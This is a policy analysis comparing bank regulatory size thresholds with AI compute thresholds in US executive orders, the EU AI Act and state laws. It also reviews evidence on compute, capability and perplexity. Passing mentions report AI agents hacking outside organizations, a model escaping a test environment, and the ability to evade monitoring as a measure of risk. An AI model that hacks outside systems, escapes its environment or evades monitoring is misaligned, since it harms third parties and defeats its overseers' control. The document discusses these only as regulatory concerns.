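Indexing keeps a threshold constant relative to the size of the economy, but it does not establish that the original level was right. The indexed threshold also depends heavily on the base year. The table uses nominal GDP of about $15 trillion in 2010, $20.6 trillion in 2018, $21.5 trillion in 2019 and $31 trillion in late 2025.

| Threshold | Share of GDP when set | Share of GDP in late 2025 | Amount that would restore the original share |
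|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, set in 2010 | 0.33% | 0.16% | $103 billion |
| $100 billion, set in 2018 | 0.49% | 0.32% | $150 billion |
| $250 billion, set in 2018 | 1.21% | 0.81% | $376 billion |
| $700 billion, set in 2019 | 3.26% | 2.26% | $1,009 billion |

If Congress had indexed the original $50 billion threshold to economic growth in 2010, it would now be about $103 billion, close to the $100 billion at which the lowest tailoring category begins. Relative to the economy, the entry point is therefore about where it was in 2010, although the duties there are lighter. Someone who thinks Congress got the number right in 2010 has no reason to raise the $100 billion threshold now. The case for $150 billion depends on Congress's judgment in 2018 that the entry point should be higher.

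The 2015 scores support that judgment, since nearly all American banks between $100 billion and $250 billion scored very low, but the 2023 failures are evidence against it. As a share of GDP, Signature was as large as a bank with about $131 billion in assets in late 2025, below the planned $150 billion threshold. SVB and First Republic were each as large as a bank with about $250 billion, well below the $370 billion at which the TIER Act would apply the full standards automatically.

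## 2023 to 2026: compute thresholds enter AI law

President Biden introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report to the federal government on the training, its measures to protect the model from theft, and the model's results in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might help someone design a pathogen, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Both numbers applied only until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, so the department could have changed them without going to Congress. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

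In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an opinion piece for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. No model on the market had crossed it that year, so at first it burdened nobody. The threshold nevertheless outlasted the order. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, it remains the reference point for most state bills, and the EU's negotiators also used it as a benchmark.

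The 2023 executive order required reports to the government, but the state laws that borrowed its compute threshold require published safety plans and, in Illinois, outside evaluations. The $50 billion bank threshold probably had a similar history, since Congress seems to have taken it from a clause about dividing work between supervisors. In both cases, lawmakers attached heavier duties to the threshold than its original drafters had in mind.

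### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and a more complicated design. It covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to CSIS, basic duties on technical documentation and copyright start at 10²³ FLOP. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

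Under the EU AI Act, training compute is only evidence of systemic risk. *Article 51* places a model in the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with less can still qualify if benchmarks or other technical evaluations show that it has them.

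As Maldonado points out, the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The bar for the legal category therefore rises as AI improves, while the presumption stays at 10²⁵ FLOP until someone changes it. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have been among the best in 2024 and well behind two years later. Its provider would then have a better argument for leaving the stricter class, but the model would be no less able to help an attacker than at release. The Basel score is also relative and has the same weakness.

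The compute total is cumulative and includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data before release. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

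The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for an amendment. These can justify opposite changes, and the Act leaves the choice to the Commission. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments to the Act, did not change Article 51, and the official text of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

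### Rebutting the presumption

According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test for high-impact capabilities or learning that it will. The duty can therefore arise before training starts.

The provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" against the classification (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). It must show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments fail, the stricter duties apply. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof, as Kathryn Judge wanted mid-sized American banks to.

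### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission may also designate individual models on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The drafters explain in *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's site, that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks, and that designation is there to complement them. Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce the criteria that the Commission must take into account:

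- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by the cost, time or energy that training took
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- (e) benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use
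- (f) its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to the model
- (g) the number of registered end users

Parameters, data and compute all measure the size of the training effort, so they will often identify the same models as the threshold. Evaluations and kinds of output give the Commission better grounds for catching a small but dangerous model. User counts come closest to what bank regulators mean by systemic importance, because they indicate how many people and firms a failure could affect.

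Like the ten factors Congress listed for FSOC, the annex's criteria have no assigned weights. A provider therefore can't calculate whether its model will qualify, and the Commission would have to explain its judgment in each case. A provider whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under these criteria by early December 2026. It did designate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), but that law uses the number of users to decide whether a service is a very large online platform or search engine. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether any provider has rebutted the presumption, because providers make their arguments to the Commission privately.

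The Commission has had little time to enforce any of this. Its powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines took effect on August 2, 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The cases raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment, which moving the compute threshold would not answer.

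### California's two tiers

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024. He argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold but dropped most of SB 1047's heavier duties. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

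The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one, covering, for example, the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

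Stricter duties apply if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. Only they face the law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, for failing to publish required documents, make required reports or follow their frameworks. Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding the stricter duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. The bank rules prevent similar avoidance by counting total consolidated assets.

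The revenue test is a reasonable measure of who can afford the paperwork, but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers would face only the lighter duties. The legislature acknowledged a related gap when it wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that California may then need another law.

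### How SB 53 counts later training

A developer must add the compute used for the original training run to the compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then upgrades it three times, using 1.2 × 10²⁵ each time. The third upgrade brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶, so the model becomes a frontier model even though no single training run reached the 10²⁶ threshold.

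California's rule is harder to avoid than Heim and Koessler's measure, which counts only pre-training compute, because a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A developer also can't drop back below the threshold, as a bank can by reducing its assets at year-end, because a model's total compute can only rise.

The rule is less clear when one company modifies another's model. If a start-up spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an openly available model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the modified model probably counts as a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The start-up used almost none, so the most natural reading is that these duties do not apply to it.

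Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a much larger one. The small model may gain much of the larger one's ability. SB 53 counts the compute used to train and later modify the small model, but its definition doesn't clearly include the compute that went into the larger one. The EU's treatment of synthetic data would count the compute used to generate the answers, but probably not the compute used to train the larger model.

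### Why California gave up a power to adjust the line

California's drafters twice considered letting officials adjust the scope of the law. An early version of what appears to be SB 1047 would have let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, set the compute threshold from 2027, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General "periodically update" a key definition, but a later version removed that power, according to the successive digests on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

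In *SB 53*, its September 2025 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The drafters also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee does not suggest that the Attorney General would have used the power badly.

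CSIS quotes a version of the power under which the Attorney General could propose ways to manage the risk from developers that have fewer resources or are behind the frontier, but could not extend the law to them without new legislation.

The final law gives the state's Department of Technology an advisory role instead. By January 1, 2027, and each year after, the department must recommend whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. According to the committee, the department may recommend criteria based on capabilities instead of compute or revenue.

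Annual advice gives legislators a regular occasion to review the compute threshold, which Congress did not provide for when it set the $50 billion threshold for banks. But legislators can ignore the advice, and companies that benefit from an outdated threshold will have a reason to lobby to keep it. The EU's procedure should be faster, because the Commission can change the threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

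### New York, Illinois and the House draft

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the original bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million.

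Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed the cost floor and the distillation clause and adopted California's language. CSIS links the distillation clause to DeepSeek-R1, a relatively cheap Chinese model that alarmed American policymakers when it was released in January 2025. Its analysts object to naming one technique in the law because developers might find other ways to make small models very capable. That is a good reason to seek a broader clause, but with no clause at all, the law covers fewer of these models.

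The cost floor would also have acted as a crude form of indexing. A developer had to exceed both the compute and cost limits, so the effective threshold would have risen as computing became cheaper. On Heim and Koessler's figures, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024, so $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, $100 million buys 2.9 × 10²⁶ in 2026 and 5.7 × 10²⁶ in 2028. Without the floor, New York's threshold stays at 10²⁶, and more developers will be able to afford to cross it. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

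Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition as California's law but also requires developers to have third parties evaluate their models. A company with a harmless model above the threshold therefore has to pay for an evaluation as well as publish documents, which makes a mistake in the threshold more expensive than in California. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, also matches California's definition, according to Maldonado. If passed, it would create the first federal threshold since the 2023 order.

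### The rules sorted by design

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Who can change the number | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, revoked | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological models | Reports to the federal government | Commerce Department | Fixed line |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Line plus designation |
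| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Model reports for all; safety frameworks for large developers | Legislature, with annual advice | Line plus second measure |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Published safety framework, incident reports | Set in the statute | Line plus second measure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Safety framework, incident reports, third-party evaluation | Set in the statute | Line plus second measure |
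| US House draft | Same as California | Not yet law | Congress, if it passes the bill | Line plus second measure |

The second measure in the state laws can exempt a developer from duties, whereas the Federal Reserve's extra indicators can only add to a bank's duties. In California, a developer faces the stricter duties only if it passes both the compute and revenue thresholds, so high revenue alone cannot bring a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations under those duties.

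The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so it covers many more models. In May 2026 figures cited by CSIS, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's presumption would cover all of these models, and the state definitions only the top three. The true numbers could be higher because developers don't always disclose their training compute.

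Epoch has also projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado uses these figures to argue that the threshold will soon cover far more models than its drafters intended. The three models of May 2026 suggest that this growth may come later than projected. Even if it does come, the number of companies covered may not grow much, since one developer can release several models a year.

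### Agreements with named companies

The Trump administration has mostly avoided numerical thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House then considered requiring a government review before release, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary. That month the government also used an export control directive to bar non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Officials were responding to what these particular models could do, without first asking how much compute had gone into them.

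The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, also relies on agreement with particular companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

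Like FSOC's designations, the accord applies to companies by name, but no authority has to prove that any of them is dangerous. The companies agreed to take part, so a lawsuit like MetLife's is unlikely. The accord can also include Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, without a debate about the size of Nvidia's own models. However, the government has less recourse if a company changes its mind. A new developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations next year would come under SB 53 automatically, but the accord would not apply to it until it signed.

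## How well training compute tracks what AI models can do

Every compute threshold is based on the assumption that models trained with more compute can do more. This holds well when models differ hugely in compute, but it seems to hold much less well among models near the legal thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below the 10²⁶ threshold.

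### The link across the whole range

The case for compute begins with scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, some of whom later founded Anthropic, showed that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute grows:

log(error) = a + b × log(compute), where b is negative

If b were −0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the error by about 11 percent, whether the developer started from 10²⁰ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

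Lower prediction error is useful to a regulator only if it comes with greater ability. Results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, suggest that it does. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that most models below 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On difficult mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. The data left out some of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute those models had used.

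A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, so Epoch AI combines about 40 of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index and relate capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b represents the quality of the training methods. Across all the models with compute estimates, k was about 0.22, so ten times the compute added about 0.5 units, or about half the difference between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65) on the same scale. Ho and colleagues give the slope of this line but not how tightly the models cluster around it.

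### Models near the threshold

Bank size explained 87 percent of the variation in systemic importance, but only 22 percent when economists removed the six largest banks. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent test for AI, which would fit the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on compute among models near the frontier. One obstacle is that companies rarely disclose the compute behind their recent closed models, as Epoch AI noted when it introduced the index.

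The closest substitute is a regression in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 percent among the 122 from major developers.

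They also split those 122 models into halves by training compute. After allowing for developer and release date, ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 75 percent in the lower half, but only to about 61 percent in the upper half. Even the upper half is not limited to models near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, since it contains 61 models and only about 30 public models had passed that threshold by April 2025.

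Mertens and colleagues also report an apparently opposite result, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They got that figure by breaking down the scores of the best early model, Llama 2 70B, and the best late one, GPT-4.5, which they estimate used about 5,000 times as much compute. With a gap that large, compute was bound to matter more than anything else, so the figure is little help in comparing a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶.

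Efficiency also varied widely within a single company, which is more relevant here. After allowing for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. A model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore match another trained with 10²⁶, although the first is well below the EU's threshold and the second is at the American one. Some of this spread probably comes from errors in the compute estimates, which for large closed models are outsiders' guesses. The regression also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now lead the field.

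Individual models near 10²⁶ FLOP show the same pattern. By May 2026, Epoch AI had counted three models above that level. On its index, GPT-4.5 scored 138, Grok 3 scored 139 and Grok 4 scored 147. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored 150, though Ho and colleagues estimate that it used about a fifth as much training compute. A threshold can still work if compute is an imprecise measure of capability, because it only has to put each model on the correct side. But GPT-5 fell below this threshold and was at least as capable as all three models above it.

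### More models cross a fixed line each year

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶, up from about 30 and 2 in April 2025. Kumar and Manning assumed that the computing used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would divide it among large and small models much as they had between 2017 and 2023.

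The forecast Maldonado cited, of more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, is the median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The figure could range from about 60 to more than 500, depending on investment, how many models are released each year, and how many of them use nearly as much compute as the largest. The median scenario projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, but Epoch had counted only three by May 2026, possibly because developers found cheaper ways to improve their models than larger training runs.

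The model counts are also uncertain. Epoch's data showed 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, but its figures for May 2026, as CSIS reported them, add up to only about 18. The compute used to train a model cannot fall later, so the two counts must use different definitions or estimates. Epoch's forecast, for example, treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because they share a pre-training run. A regulator that counted every release separately would have more models to supervise.

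Kumar and Manning found that a moving threshold would cover a much steadier number of new models each year. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would take in about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But one company could raise the threshold for everyone. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would raise it to 5 × 10²⁶, and a new model at 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt even if it was as dangerous as one the rules had covered the month before.

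### The same capability needs less compute each year

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They first estimated k within families of Llama models that Meta had built in the same way, so that differences in method would not distort it. They then measured how fast b rose among frontier models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year:

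yearly fall in compute needed = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because it worries about what a model trained with that much compute can do. Two years later, a developer can reach the same capability with a thirty-sixth of the compute, so to keep covering it the threshold would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's current threshold.

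The answer changes a lot with the assumed rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Where a 10²⁶ line would have to be after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of Ho and colleagues' range | 10²⁶ |
| 2.7 times | Ho and colleagues, with k fitted to all models | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.5 times | Mertens and colleagues, who found a 7.5-fold gain over roughly 20 months | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
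| 50 times | High end of Ho and colleagues' range | 4 × 10²² |

Even at a rate of 2.7 times a year, the compute threshold would have to fall by a factor of seven. Legislators could know that the threshold should fall and still not know what number to write into the law.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2025 to find out where gains in training efficiency come from. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, slightly less than a doubling each year. The largest models in the study used a ten-millionth of the compute in the American threshold, so the rate may be different for frontier models. But if data matters this much, two developers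 who report the same training compute may have models with very different capabilities.

One of the two trends favours lowering a fixed threshold and the other favours raising it, so the right correction depends on which danger the regulator has in mind. Lowering the threshold makes sense if the danger is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, which is no less harmful once newer models can do more. But the regulator would soon be supervising hundreds of models, since Epoch had already found at least 324 that were probably above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025. Raising the threshold makes more sense if the regulator is worried about abilities that nobody has seen yet, which will probably appear first in the most advanced models.

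### Anthropic's training totals for 2026

Until December 2026, the public mostly had outsiders' estimates of the compute used to train leading models. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates had typically been too high.

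The implications for the law depend on what Anthropic counted. McCandlish described the figure as the compute for a single training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. He also said it includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That makes the figure fairly close to California's measure, which also counts reinforcement learning.

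The two measures could still differ. California counts all the training behind a model, so a figure for the latest run alone would be too low if Anthropic made a new release by continuing to train an older model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably do train some models this way. Nesov also points out that "most" is compatible with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded 10²⁶.

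If the figures match California's measure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under California, New York or Illinois law. Yet every Claude model on Epoch's list from February to July 2026 scored at least 152, while Grok 4, which is above the threshold, scored 147. The state thresholds have almost certainly excluded models more capable than some they cover.

The consequences for Anthropic may be modest. California requires a company to publish a safety framework if it has trained even one model above 10²⁶, but the duty to report on each new frontier model would not apply to models below that threshold. A developer that used equally efficient methods and never trained a model above 10²⁶ would have neither duty. The EU's threshold probably covers more of these models, because it is lower, at 10²⁵. Kaplan did not give totals for individual models, and some may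 be below that threshold too.

backslashN sees the disclosure as a problem for proposed international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to build dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, rebuilding it would still take about 10²⁶. Both numbers are guesses, and if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed would soon fall much further.

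### What a training total leaves out

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company needs it for experiments as well as for training the models it releases. Kumar and Manning assumed that only 40 percent of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 would go into training released models, with the rest going to research experiments and running models for users. A legal compute total for one model excludes the company's failed experiments, even though the company may have learned from them how to train that model with less compute.

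The total also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs, which matters most for reasoning models. Since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the highest score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Part of the difference comes from extra reinforcement learning, which California and the EU both count, and part comes from longer thinking during use, which neither counts. GPT-5.5 scored 159, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more compute on each answer, scored 162. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, but a three-point gain would equal about two and a half months of progress at the frontier.

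Distillation also gives a small model capability that its own training compute does not reflect, so Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate. They could not be sure they had found them all, because companies seldom explain how they built a model. They mention, for example, that OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

Tools can also change what a model can do, even without further training. Developers add software that lets a model run code, search the web or split a task among several copies of itself. The ECI largely leaves out this effect too, because Ho and colleagues excluded systems with software built for one benchmark to keep the comparison between models fair. A regulator who cares about misuse would want to know what the model can do with the best tools available, which may be considerably more.

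### The proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested tracking how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is:

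log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, and a lower value means better prediction. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. It tested the models after pre-training, using text from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

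Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until people can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. In the same passage, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Perplexity would avoid the second drift for pre-training. If a developer finds better data or a better design, the model predicts text more accurately, which lowers its perplexity, but its compute total stays the same. Perplexity also shows changes in the pace of progress that a compute total could miss. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by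 about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

The slow years are a problem for the proposal, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in perplexity, yet they are 27 points apart on Epoch's index. A limit based on perplexity alone would have registered almost none of that progress. Mowshowitz also mentions researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from the way it was measured, but doubts it.

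Kaplan's first objection is that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and taught models much of what they gained in those years. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists Kaplan's examples, with scores on Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Log-perplexity after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
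| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best of the four at predicting text, but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A developer can also change the number without making a model safer, by altering the mix of training material or the format of the test. Even honest figures are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 180. If one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.72. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would also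 have to test their models on the same text. Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared for now, because each company used its own code.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting how far developers may improve pre-training will lead them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. This incentive problem looks the hardest to solve, since a better test would not remove it. It would be smaller if the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal covered the finished model as well.

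Kaplan, who has offered to share data with OpenAI, would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers lawmakers have in mind than compute or perplexity, but developers can assess them fully only once a model exists.

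## Which lessons from bank thresholds carry over to compute thresholds

American lawmakers and regulators have spent much of the time since 2010 correcting the faults of a size threshold for banks. Lawmakers writing AI rules could copy most of these corrections, but some depend on facts about banks that aren't true of AI developers.

### Compute as a first filter

The $50 billion line put Zions under many of the same duties as JPMorgan Chase, although its score for systemic importance was only 3. That mistake would have burdened Zions far less if crossing the line had only led the Fed to look more closely. Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds only to trigger this kind of scrutiny. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test its model, and the results would determine which safety measures the model needed. Some precautions, such as protecting the model from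 theft, could start at the threshold, but the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

The general principle is to attach light, reversible duties to a crude measure and keep burdensome ones for measures that track risk more closely. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, apply it to three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold identifies the models worth examining. A capability threshold, based on what a model can do in tests, determines when it needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine decisions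 on their own.

A filter can miss capable models, because nobody examines those below it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, OpenAI's small 2024 reasoning model. It could beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below that level too. A first filter therefore has to be low enough to include many harmless models, which is reasonable only if its duties stay light. They may not stay light, since lawmakers attached heavier duties to both the $50 billion line and the 10²⁶ threshold than the original drafters intended. Still, this lesson carries over better than the others, because it holds even if compute is only a rough guide to danger.

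### A second measure near the threshold

Asset size separated the six largest American banks from the rest but was a poor way to rank mid-sized banks, so Congress used the list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) to keep State Street under the full rules. Compute also seems to be a poor way to rank models near the legal thresholds, which is a reason to add a second measure for those models.

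A threshold that uses two measures covers different models depending on whether the law joins them with "or" or "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares two versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough compute that one could expect it to perform as well as such a model from 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and required both the compute and a training cost above $100 million. As training methods improved, the May version would still have covered models that reached the 2024 level of performance with less compute, while the final version would have excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train, however capable they were. California's current law also uses "and" for its stricter duties.

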